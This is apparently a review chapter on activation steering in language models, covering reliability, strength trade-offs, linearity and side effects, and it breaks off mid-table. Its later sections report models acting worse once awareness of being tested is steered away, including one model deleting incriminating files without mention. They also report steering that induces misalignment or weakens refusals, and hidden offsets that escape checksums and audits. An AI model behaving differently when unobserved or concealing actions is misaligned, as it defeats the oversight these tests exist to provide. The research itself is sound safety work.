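Braun found two properties of the training activations that predict how well a behaviour responds. One is how closely the individual differences agree in direction. Let $\Delta_i$ be the activation difference for pair $i$, and $\theta_i$ its angle to the average difference $b$. Taking the dot product of $b$ with itself gives

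$$\|b\| = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|\Delta_i\|\cos\theta_i.$$

If the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, and $b$ is shorter. A typical difference was about twice as long as $b$ for the behaviours that responded best, and more than four times as long for those that responded worst. The lengths vary little within a behaviour, so these ratios imply that the average cosine between a difference and $b$ was about 0.5 for the best behaviours and less than 0.25 for the worst.

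The other predictor is how well the two kinds of activation separate along $b$. Braun projected every activation onto $b$ and computed

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}},$$

the distance between the two averages in units of their spread. Across the 36 behaviours, both predictors correlate significantly with the size of the steering effect and with the share of questions that move the wrong way. Both need only the activations already used to compute the vector, so they cost almost nothing to check.

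For behaviours that responded poorly to steering, the activations for the two answers overlapped along $b$, but a classifier could still find another direction that separated them completely. This is weak evidence that the model distinguishes the two answers clearly and that the average difference misses the right direction, because Braun fitted and tested the classifier on the same 1,000 activations. In 4,096 dimensions, some direction will separate almost any 1,000 points.

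Changing the kind of training prompt did not make steering reliable. Braun tested seven kinds, including explicit instructions and worked examples of the behaviour. The resulting vectors differed widely, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but no kind of prompt was clearly better than the others, and a behaviour that responded well to one usually responded well to the rest. Braun concludes that the trouble lies in how the model represents the behaviour. On single questions, however, the results for different kinds of prompt agreed much less and sometimes ran in opposite directions, so which questions go wrong depends on the vector as well as the behaviour.

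Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no such predictor. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and had GPT-4.1 grade the written answers. The correlation between the grades and the separation of the positive and negative examples was −0.045. However, they measured separation as a plain difference, without dividing by the spread as $d'$ does, and they graded whole answers, while Braun compared two logits. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of Braun's experiments, lists the single model and the multiple-choice format as limitations. Quite possibly, $d'$ predicts shifts between two given answers but not success in open-ended text.

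The type of behaviour also predicts, more roughly, whether steering will work. For personality traits, Bas and Novak's vectors matched prompting, averaging 90.8 out of 100 against 87.9 for prompting. For public figures such as Marie Curie, the vectors scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. A constant vector computed from a few prompts can shift the model's general tone to sound cheerful, but it can hardly supply the facts about Curie needed to imitate her.

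Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, report a similar divide. For each of three models, they built contrast vectors from the model's own mistakes. Accuracy rose by an average of 10.1 points on questions about social bias, 5.2 on moral judgement and 34.8 on truthfulness and sycophancy. On science questions and a law-school admission test, only one of the three models improved consistently. This may be a limit of contrast vectors, or of steering on questions where the model lacks the knowledge. It isn't a limit of offsets in general, because offsets trained by reinforcement learning have produced large gains in mathematics.

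### Reworded prompts

Someone who uses a steering vector can't control how people phrase their requests. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested whether a vector computed with one wording of a task works with another. The 12 tasks, such as giving the plural of a word, have short answers, and each task has eight wordings ("The opposite of X is", "antonym(X) =" and so on). Each vector is the average activation on prompts with correct examples minus the average on prompts with incorrect ones. Testing each vector on the task's other seven wordings gives 4,032 combinations across six models.

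The following results are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Same wording | Other wordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plural | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Antonym | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Capital of a country | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| Past tense | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| English to Spanish | 83.3% | 65.6% |

Of the nine tasks where vectors worked well enough with their original wording to make the comparison meaningful, only translation lost more than 10 points when the wording changed. Vectors moved to a different style, from a question to a formula, did as well as those moved between two questions. When a transfer failed, it was usually because the vector had also worked poorly with its original wording.

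Nadaf's results are more encouraging than Braun's, but they are somewhat optimistic because Nadaf reports accuracy at the best layer and strength. Nadaf's tasks also have one right answer that the model often already knows, whereas many of Braun's behaviours are attitudes that may take a different form in each question.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes another predictor, which is how well a concept in the middle of the network aligns with the model's output matrix. Across 24 concepts, this alignment had a correlation with the strongest steering effect of 0.86 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.90 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Where the alignment was missing, steering had no effect. But in 10 of Nadaf's 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though the right answer could not be decoded from any layer with the output matrix. Nadaf's vectors worked best in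 layers 2 to 8, early enough for the rest of the network to compute an answer from them. Alignment with the output matrix may matter mainly for vectors that promote particular words directly.

### The price of more strength

Strengthening a vector that has too little effect can quickly ruin the text. In *Steerable by Design* (2026), doubling the strength factor of a difference-of-means vector from 0.2 to 0.4 in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model raised the score for expressing the concept from 0.50 to 0.82. The combined score for fluency and following the instruction fell from 1.01 to 0.25. At a factor of 4, the combined score was 0.04, but the concept score was even higher because the judge could recognise words related to the concept in text that no longer made sense.

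In Bas and Novak's experiments, the target behaviour's score rose with steering strength, peaked, and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones. The steered average probably includes impractical settings, since they tried strengths up to 20. More training examples moved the peak to higher strengths, at least for the vegan persona they examined in detail.

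Accuracy suffers too. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) compares prompting with feature steering, a related way of changing activations.

| Model and measure | Unmodified | Prompted | Steered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B, coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 70B, accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% |
| Llama 70B, coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 |

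The larger model lost less, but its 12-point drop would still rule out most uses. The drop isn't always this large. Most of Cui and Chen's vectors had a negligible effect on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The exceptions were the vectors for truthfulness and sycophancy, which had by far the largest gains.

Steering often works within a range of strengths between too weak and too strong. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), a model learned through steering to ask seven kinds of question, and for five of them the target behaviour increased at first with little loss of fluency as strength rose. Taimeskhanov and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simplified model, in which tokens unrelated to the target concept always reach their peak probability at a lower strength than related ones. Over some range of strengths, the unrelated tokens therefore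 become less likely while the related ones can still become more likely.

Since the best strength differs between prompts, one remedy is to choose a destination for the activation and add only as much as it takes to get there. If $\hat b$ is the steering direction scaled to length 1 and $\tau$ the target position along it, then

$$h \;\to\; h + (\tau - h \cdot \hat b)\,\hat b.$$

With direction $\hat b = (1,0)$ and target $\tau = 5$, steering moves an activation of $(2,4)$ by 3 and leaves $(5,4)$ unchanged. A constant push of 3 would move $(5,4)$ past the target to $(8,4)$. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares steering to a target position with steering at a fixed strength. For compassion, fixed strengths of 4 or more raised the average response length from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, while steering to a target kept responses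 no longer than those of the model with a suitable prompt. For honesty, the length stayed stable with either method, so the benefit of steering to a target depends on the behaviour.

### One direction, four behaviours

Scaling a steering vector up or down makes sense only if adding more of it produces more of the same behaviour. Chris Olah of Anthropic describes this assumption as part of the linear representation hypothesis, under which a vector's length represents the intensity of a feature and the sum of two vectors represents the presence of both features. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a counterexample to each part.

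In the first experiment, Hewitt trained a single direction $v$ together with four strengths, $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_4$. Adding $v$ at each strength steered the model towards a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment. In the second, he trained $v_1$ and $v_2$ so that each steered the model towards its own task, while their sum $v_1 + v_2$ steered it towards a third, unrelated task.

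Defenders of contrast vectors object that trained vectors in general may not correspond to anything the model uses. Hewitt replies that he sees no reason to call an average of activations in a high-dimensional space natural, and that trained vectors steer better. He argues that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes his examples. He accepts that such a definition may exist and that some directions may behave linearly.

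A defender of linear features can also reply that behaviour can switch in this way even if every logit responds linearly to the vector. Suppose three tokens start with logits of 0, −5 and −25, and the vector adds 0, 5 and 10 to them per unit of strength. Without steering, the first token has a probability of 99%. At a strength of 2, the second token has a probability of 99%, and at a strength of 5, the third does.

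Adding two vectors together can have a similarly surprising result. Suppose three tokens have equal logits, and $v_1$ adds $(8,-8,4)$ to them while $v_2$ adds $(-8,8,4)$. The first token becomes the most likely with $v_1$ alone, and the second with $v_2$ alone. Together the vectors add $(0,0,8)$, so the third token becomes the most likely. In this example, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are mixtures of simpler linear features, and each includes a push towards the third token that its main effect hides.

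Hewitt's two main results therefore don't establish how the model represents concepts, but his practical advice holds either way. An operator can't infer from a vector's success at one strength what it will do at another, and two vectors that work separately need to be tested together.

### Many vectors for one behaviour

Different vectors can also have the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* gives a short proof for small offsets. Let $J$ be the matrix of sensitivities of the logits to the activation, so that adding $b$ changes the logits by about $Jb$. If $Jb_0 = 0$ for some vector $b_0$, then

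$$J(b + b_0) = Jb,$$

and nobody can tell $b$ from $b + b_0$ by looking at the output. The vocabulary is much larger than the activation, so there may be no $b_0$ for which $Jb_0$ is exactly zero. There are usually many for which it is very small, and the same argument then holds approximately.

The researchers added random vectors at right angles to steering vectors for five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen. They measured the difference in behaviour with Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. The averages were 0.12 and 0.13. This shows that a random addition does little harm. A random direction in thousands of dimensions will mostly miss the few that affect the behaviour.

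The study also compared vectors from two extraction methods. Their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their behavioural effects differed by less than 0.27. In the extreme case, sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions but their effects differed by only 0.19. Similar effects are informative only if both vectors move the trait well away from its unsteered level, because two vectors that do nothing also match.

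*I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, a post from a 2024 research programme, starts with a MELBO vector that made a small Qwen model answer everything in Python. The experimenter then used gradient descent to search for vectors that were orthogonal to it and to each other but produced the same activations eight layers later. The search found hundreds in a space of only 2,048 dimensions, and most of them made the model write code on any prompt.

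The new vectors had to be much longer than the original. When the experimenter shortened some of them to the original's length, the model stopped writing code. This is expected if the effect of a vector $b$ depends only on $g \cdot b$ for some fixed direction $g$. Among $k$ orthogonal vectors of length 1, the squared components along $g$ add up to at most $\|g\|^2$, so if all the components are equal, none can exceed $\|g\|/\sqrt{k}$. For 800 vectors to each have the same effect as one that points along $g$, each must be about 28 times as long.

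The same geometry does not correctly predict the effect of averaging the vectors. If every vector has the same component along $g$, so does their average, which should therefore also produce code. But when the average of the first 20 vectors was added, the model refused the request, as it normally would, and wrote no code. With the average of the first three, it complied in ordinary prose. The network evidently does not respond linearly to vectors of this length, and the experimenter suspects that they may be unlike anything the model normally produces.

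Results on reasoning are mixed. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, orthogonal replacements for the trained vectors at two layers did worse than the originals. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*. They trained a vector at each of several layers to make a 1.5-billion-parameter model imitate a version of itself trained by reinforcement learning, then trained seven more sets, each orthogonal to all the earlier ones. On a science test, the model scored 67.5% with the first set and 62.0% with the eighth. Larger models' scores fell even less from one set to the next.

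Two differences between the experiments could explain this. Cai's group steered several layers at once, and they trained their vectors to imitate another model, which gives feedback on every token. In the earlier study, the reward came only at the end of an answer. The first vectors were still the best in both studies, so the choice of direction matters. But the best vector need not be the model's own representation of the behaviour. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports two ordinary contrast vectors that work on the same questions but point in different directions. One was computed on those questions and the other on a different set.

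### What a model reports and what it does

The easiest way to check whether steering has changed a model's attitude is to ask the model. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested whether the answers can be trusted. They steered four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards or away from risk. They then measured self-report with two questionnaires designed for people, and separately measured behaviour with two games in which the player can keep turning over cards or pumping up a balloon for more reward, at the risk of losing it.

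The nine methods for building the vectors fall into four groups. An effect counted as real only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of eight random vectors of the same length. The table shows how many combinations of method, model and test passed.

| Source of the vector | Behaviour | Self-report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Descriptions of risk-takers or of broad personality types | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
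| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 | weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

Vectors made from descriptions changed what the models said about themselves but not how they played, even at higher strengths. Vectors made from the models' own choices typically shifted play by 42 standard deviations, but questionnaire answers by only 1.8.

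Vectors learned from instructions seemed to affect both questionnaire answers and game play, until the researchers removed directions associated with superficial cues, such as choosing larger quantities. These vectors then kept only 32% of their effect on play. Vectors learned from choices kept 74%, but only 7% of their effect carried over from one game to the other. If a vector makes a model turn over more cards but doesn't make it pump up a balloon further, it has probably captured a habit in one game rather than a general taste for risk. The study is therefore stronger evidence for two separate routes to the outputs than for a hidden attitude that the questionnaires miss.

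As a remedy, Kocielnik and colleagues propose adding two vectors, one for self-report and one for behaviour. Self-report and behaviour moved together in 91% of these combinations. Hewitt showed that two vectors need not combine as expected, but these usually did. When the researchers reversed the sign of the self-report vector, self-report and behaviour moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases, up from 8.5%. The model then described itself as cautious while playing boldly, or the reverse. A questionnaire is therefore a poor test of whether steering has changed what a model does.

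### Gates and variable strength

Many of these failures come from adding the same vector everywhere. Conditional activation steering (CAST), a method from Lee and colleagues, adds it only in a chosen context. As *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) explains, CAST uses a second vector $c$, which represents the context, and compares it with the current activation:

$$h \;\to\; \begin{cases} h + \alpha b & \text{if } \cos(h, c) > \theta,\\ h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

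A company could use this to steer only answers about medicine. The threshold $\theta$ determines how often the gate opens by mistake and how often it stays shut when it should open.

*GAPS* (2026) uses two gates to control whether each entry of the activation receives the offset. The first, fixed in advance, allows the offset only on entries that distinguish the wanted concept from the unwanted one. The second allows it only when the entry's current value is more typical of the unwanted concept.

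These gates can limit damage to unrelated text. They are less suited to Braun's problem, where the vector pushed the wrong way on questions that were meant to be steered. A gate that detects the subject would open on all of those questions. To help, a gate would have to predict the sign of $\nabla m(h) \cdot b$, which depends on how the later layers will respond.

The best evidence that varying the strength helps comes from Cai and colleagues. Their fixed vectors recovered over 85% of the gain from reinforcement learning on most tasks, but worked poorly in the last few layers. They replaced the fixed vector there with

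$$h \;\to\; h + \sigma(a \cdot h)\,u,$$

where $u$ is the direction and $\sigma(a \cdot h)$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the strength for each token. This improved the results at all four late layers they tried. A control with as many parameters but a constant strength did not. In the late layers most of the learned strengths were close to 0 or 1, so training had produced something like an on-off switch. A vector in an early layer needs this less, since the layers after it can turn a constant push into one that depends on the text.

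Even without training, steering strength can also depend on the activation. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, want to reduce gender bias, in the sense of prejudice. A constant push towards "female" would correct some sentences and overcorrect others, so they remove the gender direction from each activation by directional ablation. Their bias score is based on the difference between the probabilities of a female and a male answer, and zero is ideal.

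| Model | Unsteered | Difference of means | Weighted difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

The weighted version gives more influence to sentences where the model's preference is strong, and measures each activation from the average for neutral sentences. Bias fell in all eight models tested, but by very different amounts. The correction's effectiveness is limited by how closely the component along the vector tracks the model's actual preference. In Llama, the correlation between the two was 0.84 for the difference of means and 0.98 for the weighted version. Both steered columns use variable strength, so they show the value of a better vector but not how much a constant offset would have achieved.

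### Penalties for side effects

Gradient training allows a more direct remedy, which is to include the side effects in the loss. A simple version is

$$L(b) = -\log p_b(y \mid x) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x')\,\big\|\,p_b(\cdot \mid x')\big).$$

The first term rewards the wanted response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The second penalises changes from the unsteered model $p_0$ on some other text $x'$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

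Hewitt trains his vectors with a penalty based on this divergence and argues that they preserve text quality better than contrast vectors do. But his own experiments show that a penalty restrains a vector only under the conditions used in training. A vector that behaves well at one strength may behave differently at another, or when combined with a second vector. A penalty can also restrain a vector too much if it applies to the prompts that steering is meant to change. Wu's group saw the same kind of problem in BiPO.

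Other methods target a particular kind of damage. *Don't Lose Focus* addresses the disruption to attention that an offset can cause by changing the queries. It removes the part of that change that lies along the keys, which leaves the attention weights unchanged. This also removes any useful effect of steering through attention.

An operator who can't retrain the vector might still be able to predict what else it will change. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tries to do this before any steering, using the vector, the model's weights and unsteered text. One forecast ranks other behaviours by how strongly they will change, and another gives the direction of each change. The method covers only vectors that reliably change their target behaviour, so the operator has to test for that first.

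## Safety uses and risks of steering with offsets

### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues published a method with Anthropic for building "persona vectors", which are steering vectors for character traits such as a tendency to flatter the user. The method needs only a plain-language description of the trait, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Software uses the description to produce responses with and without the trait. The vector is the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the layer where it steers most strongly.

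A developer can suppress the trait by subtracting the vector while the model runs. They can also monitor the component of an activation along the vector, since a rise may mean the model is about to show the trait.

The vector has a less obvious use during fine-tuning. Suppose a developer has data that teach something useful but would also make the model more sycophantic. The developer adds the sycophancy vector to the activations throughout training and removes it afterwards. This sounds backwards, but a simplified calculation shows why it can help. Say the data favour activations whose component along the vector is $t$. If an offset already supplies $\alpha$, the weights only have to learn the remainder,

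$$w = t - \alpha,$$

and $w$ is what the model keeps once the offset is gone. With $t = 3$ and $\alpha = 3$, the weights learn nothing in this direction. With $\alpha = -2$ they learn 5, so subtracting the trait during training leaves the model with more of it.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) describes an experiment in which subtracting an offset backfired. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on data that made it misaligned, meaning that it behaved harmfully even on subjects the data did not cover. Steering the model away from the misaligned persona during training raised the misalignment rate from 24% to 51%, while steering with a random vector of the same length lowered it. They ran each condition only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

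A trait can also remain in a model after an edit seems to have removed it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports experiments in which a weight edit suppressed misalignment, but a prompt that invited the misalignment brought it back. If a model rarely shows a trait on ordinary prompts, that is therefore only weak evidence that the trait is gone.

### Steering against awareness of being tested

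A model that behaves well because it internally represents its situation as a test may behave differently in real use. Testers can check for this by using steering to weaken that representation and seeing whether the model's behavior changes.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes this experiment with 14 vectors. Four were contrast vectors from pairs of prompts, such as one stating that the assistant is being tested and another that it is talking with a user. The other ten came from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into directions with recognisable meanings, such as "fake or suspicious content". Anthropic subtracted each vector at every token and ran tests that included honeypots, scenarios that offer the model a tempting chance to misbehave.

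| Test | Unsteered model mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Older model, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

In the honeypots, most vectors produced misaligned actions at rates of 5% or less, and some produced none. Ten random features of the same length as the chosen features produced no misaligned actions, so the effect depends on more than the size of the offset.

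Anthropic concludes that the model's good conduct depends partly on its awareness of being tested. The same steering had a stronger effect on an earlier snapshot of the model, which sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4. Later training therefore seems to have also improved the model's conduct in ways that don't depend on this awareness.

These figures don't estimate how often the model misbehaves outside tests. Anthropic chose steering strengths that made the effects as visible as possible without ruining the text, which pushes the rates up. The vectors may also have removed some of the model's ethics along with its suspicion, or impaired its reasoning. In one transcript, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the deletion, which is unusual when the model misbehaves without steering. But the steered model may still have been partly aware that it was being tested, which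 would make the rates too low.

Anthropic has repeated the experiment on later models, with varying results. According to hugobowne's summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, steering Claude Mythos Preview against test awareness made it cooperate more with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. In Claude Opus 4.7, the same kind of steering increased deception more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) adds an experiment on Claude Mythos 5's awareness of being graded. Steering against this awareness changed how the model communicated during coding tasks.

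A 0% failure rate on a test gives less assurance when a modest internal change to the model raises it to 8%. The steered Sonnet 4.5 still behaved better than its predecessor in the honeypots, however, so one could find the whole series reassuring.

### Reducing social prejudice

Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Perspectives*, used steering vectors to counter stereotypes about age, race, gender and other characteristics. In one test question, the police stop a speeding car with David Li and Timothy Schneider inside, and the model has to say who was driving, which the text doesn't reveal. Mistral 7B chose David Li when unsteered and "Can't answer" when steered.

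The group built a vector for each characteristic from 300 pairs of such questions from the BBQ benchmark. One version of the study reports average improvements of 12.2% for Mistral, 4.7% for Llama and 3.2% for Qwen. In another version, which covers only Mistral, the vectors raised the BBQ score by 12.8%, compared with 8.9% for an instruction to be fair and 6.2% for LoRA fine-tuning on the same data.

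On StereoSet, which measures how likely the model finds stereotyped sentences, fine-tuning did best and the vectors gained only 1%. Since half of the BBQ questions have no answer in the text, a vector could raise the BBQ score just by making the model abstain more often. The vectors also gained 8.3% on CLEAR-Bias, whose tasks include sentence completion, which suggests that they do somewhat more than increase abstention. They slightly reduced general ability. In tuning, the best strength raised BBQ accuracy by 13.6% and lowered accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test by 3.8%.

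For a developer, how much the results vary between models matters more than the best result. A method that gains 12% on one model and 3% on another needs testing on each model before anyone relies on it.

### Weakened refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and an offset with an unrelated purpose can undo part of that training. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested offsets that a company might well want to use, one to make models refuse fewer innocent requests and another to make them answer in JSON, a data format that other programs can read.

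Both vectors worked as intended. Gemma 7B, for instance, went from refusing 18% of harmless prompts to 1%, and its share of valid JSON answers rose from 69% to 81%. But the steered models also complied with more harmful requests, and automated searches for prompts that get past the refusals succeeded much more often, in some cases over 80% of the time. The attacker in these tests could not see or change the vector.

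The damage from the compliance vector is unsurprising, because it makes refusal less likely in every context. The JSON vector is more worrying, because a data format has nothing to do with safety. Xiong and colleagues trace the problem to the first few tokens of the answer, where a model normally begins its refusal. A JSON answer has to start with a curly bracket, which prevents the model from opening with an apology, and once the model has begun to answer, it tends to continue. The mathematics vector that mostly promoted the opening word "To" also worked by changing the start of the answer.

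*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) audited contrast vectors for a range of traits in six open models. Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate of simple attacks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without an attack, the changes were mostly below 15 points.

The name of a trait was a poor guide to the effect. A vector for sycophancy generally weakened refusals, as one might guess, but a vector for coordinating with other AI systems strengthened them. The geometry was a better guide. Earlier research had found a direction in the activations that largely controls refusal. If $\hat r$ is that direction scaled to length 1, steering changes the activation's component along it by

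$$\alpha\, b \cdot \hat r = \alpha\,\|b\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $b$ and $\hat r$. At a strength of 1, a vector of length 10 with a cosine of $-0.2$ lowers the component by 2.

In five of the six models, this cosine had a correlation of between −0.92 and −0.95 with the vector's effect on attacks. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, showed no clear relationship. The correlations probably overstate the relationship a little, because they come from the type of attack where the pattern was clearest. They did not weaken with model size, and the same overlap had a larger effect in the larger Qwen models than in the smaller ones.

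Reversing a harmful vector doesn't always make a model safer. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) reports that adding the vectors and subtracting them both made some attacks on Llama-3.1-8B more effective. A single refusal direction can't explain this, because changing the sign of $\alpha$ should reverse the effect.

### Broad misbehaviour from a narrow offset

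In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes, and the model began to give hostile or harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. This surprising result is called emergent misalignment.

Persona vectors may explain why training a model on a narrow habit can make it broadly misaligned. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes them as gateways that affect behaviour in almost every context. During training, shifting the model's persona lowers the loss faster than learning the narrow habit does, so gradient descent shifts the persona. Steering experiments support this explanation, since adding the persona direction induces misalignment and subtracting it suppresses misalignment.

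An offset is even less likely than fine-tuning to stay narrow, because it adds the same push whether a question is about code or medicine. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind BiPO, tested this on six open models in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code, averaged the difference in activations between the tuned and original versions, and added that average to the original's activations. They counted coherent answers to harmful requests in two standard test sets.

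For Qwen3.5-27B, the rate rose from 0% to 23% on one set and 35% on the other. Across all six models, the steered rates ranged from 11% to 58% on the first set and from 15% to 62% on the second, compared with less than 5% without steering. Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code had no comparable effect, so the effect depends on the content of the training data.

The steered models also misbehaved more often than the fine-tuned models that supplied the vectors. Cao and colleagues take this to mean that steering can be more dangerous than fine-tuning. But the comparison depends heavily on steering strength, and they added three times the average difference. In separate tests on Qwen3.5-27B, adding the average difference at its natural size (a strength of 1) reproduced little of the fine-tuned model's misbehaviour. The rate was only 0.3% at that strength, but it reached 37% at a strength of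 2.5.

In these tests, a rise in compliance with harmful requests looks more like weakened refusals than broad misbehaviour. Betley's fine-tuned models often still refused direct harmful requests, and their misalignment showed up mainly in open-ended conversation. Better evidence of broad misbehaviour comes from a vector trained on a single example, which made a model write insecure code and also give harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions. Other researchers have found vectors whose effects stayed mostly within one subject, so broad misbehaviour is a risk with some offsets but not all.

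### Changes that leave the weights intact

People who download a model can compute a checksum of its weights, a short code that changes if even one weight does, and compare it with the developer's. The check does not detect offsets, because the software that runs the model can load a steering vector from a small separate file without changing any weights.

The same gap affects audits of behaviour. An auditor who tests the published model sees how it behaves without an offset, but an operator can add one afterwards. *Noise Out, Bias In* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with access to the serving software can push a model towards prejudiced answers in a way that inspecting the weights or the prompt does not reveal.

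Like an offset, a hidden system prompt changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. But an offset is harder to inspect, because a prompt is readable text, while an inspector can tell little about the effect of a list of 3,584 numbers until someone runs the model with it.

### Whether a model can notice steering

A model may be able to detect an offset added to its activations. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added vectors for particular concepts to the activations of Claude models, then asked each model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. The models sometimes detected the vectors, but not reliably. A vector for a concept such as bread has no obvious connection with the idea of being steered, so a model that correctly reports an injection seems to need some access to its own activations, as *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) points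 out.

Small models can appear to detect injected thoughts when they have only become more likely to answer "yes" in general. Hahami's group had traced the apparent detection to this shift. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same shift across a range of layers and strengths, and the shift accounts for the whole rise in "yes" answers about injected thoughts. Larger models such as Claude Opus 4 may not have this problem.

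*Latent Introspection* (2026) used a more demanding design, injecting a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while the model processed earlier text and stopping before it wrote anything. The model could still detect the injection, so it can't have relied on noticing something odd in its own steered output.

Models can detect that they have been steered more easily than they can identify the concept involved. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reached this conclusion from nearly 88,000 trials with 821 concepts in a Qwen and a Llama model. Its detection rates exclude incoherent replies, which became more common as steering strength rose, so the rates at high strengths cover only trials where the model could still write sensibly. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites separate work by Lederman and Mahowald (2026), which similarly found that models often noticed an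 anomaly and then made up a concept to go with it. Lederman and Mahowald also considered a simpler explanation, in which steering makes ordinary text look improbable to the model, and the model infers that something is wrong.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) sets out a further objection from sceptics, that a model could learn to recognise the typical signature of a steering vector without monitoring its own states in any deeper sense. In some cases, the models in its experiments failed to distinguish real steering from a condition with unaltered activations.

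In *Steering Awareness* (2025), researchers trained small models to notice when they were being steered. The best model detected 95.5% of injected vectors for concepts outside the training set, with no false alarms, and named the concept in 71% of cases. Noticing the vector did not enable the models to resist it.

Models that detect steering could undermine the experiments with test awareness. Hardly anyone outside a laboratory steers a model, so a model that notices steering has good reason to conclude that it is being tested, which is the belief the vector is meant to remove. The low detection rates in Claude models suggest that this was not a serious problem in 2025, but it could become one, since a small amount of fine-tuning was enough to make detection reliable.

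### Testing and repairing steered models

Safety tests on the unsteered model can't reveal most of these problems. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend testing the model with its offset switched on, and Xiong and colleagues call for similar audits, even when the developer built the vector from harmless data. The tests need to use the same strength that users will encounter. In the emergent misalignment experiments, the rate of harmful answers fell from 37% at a strength of 2.5 to zero at a strength of 5, but only 4 of the 313 answers at the higher strength were coherent. A tester who checked only for harmful answers at that strength would have called the model safe.

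Keeping the strength low reduces the harm steering does to safety. Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness under seven conditions, including one with no attack. Averaged across these vectors and conditions, steering Llama-3.1-8B raised the success rate of harmful requests by 2 points at a strength of 0.5, 11 points at 1 and 24 points at 1.5. For Qwen2.5-14B, the increases were 8, 18 and 26 points. Halving the strength from 1 to 0.5 at least halved the increase in all three models tested, but it also weakens the behaviour the developer wanted.

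Another option is to repair the steering vector. Li and colleagues removed the part that lies along the refusal direction, which reduced the effect on attacks but did not eliminate it. Li and Kasneci also use directional ablation, but their method learns which direction to remove from the vector. They train this direction so that the steered model refuses harmful requests at least as often as the original model. To limit side effects, the steered model must not refuse more harmless requests, and its answers to prompts that call for the steered behaviour must stay close to those it gives with the unrepaired vector.

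The table shows the average share of harmful requests that succeeded, at a strength of 1.

| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
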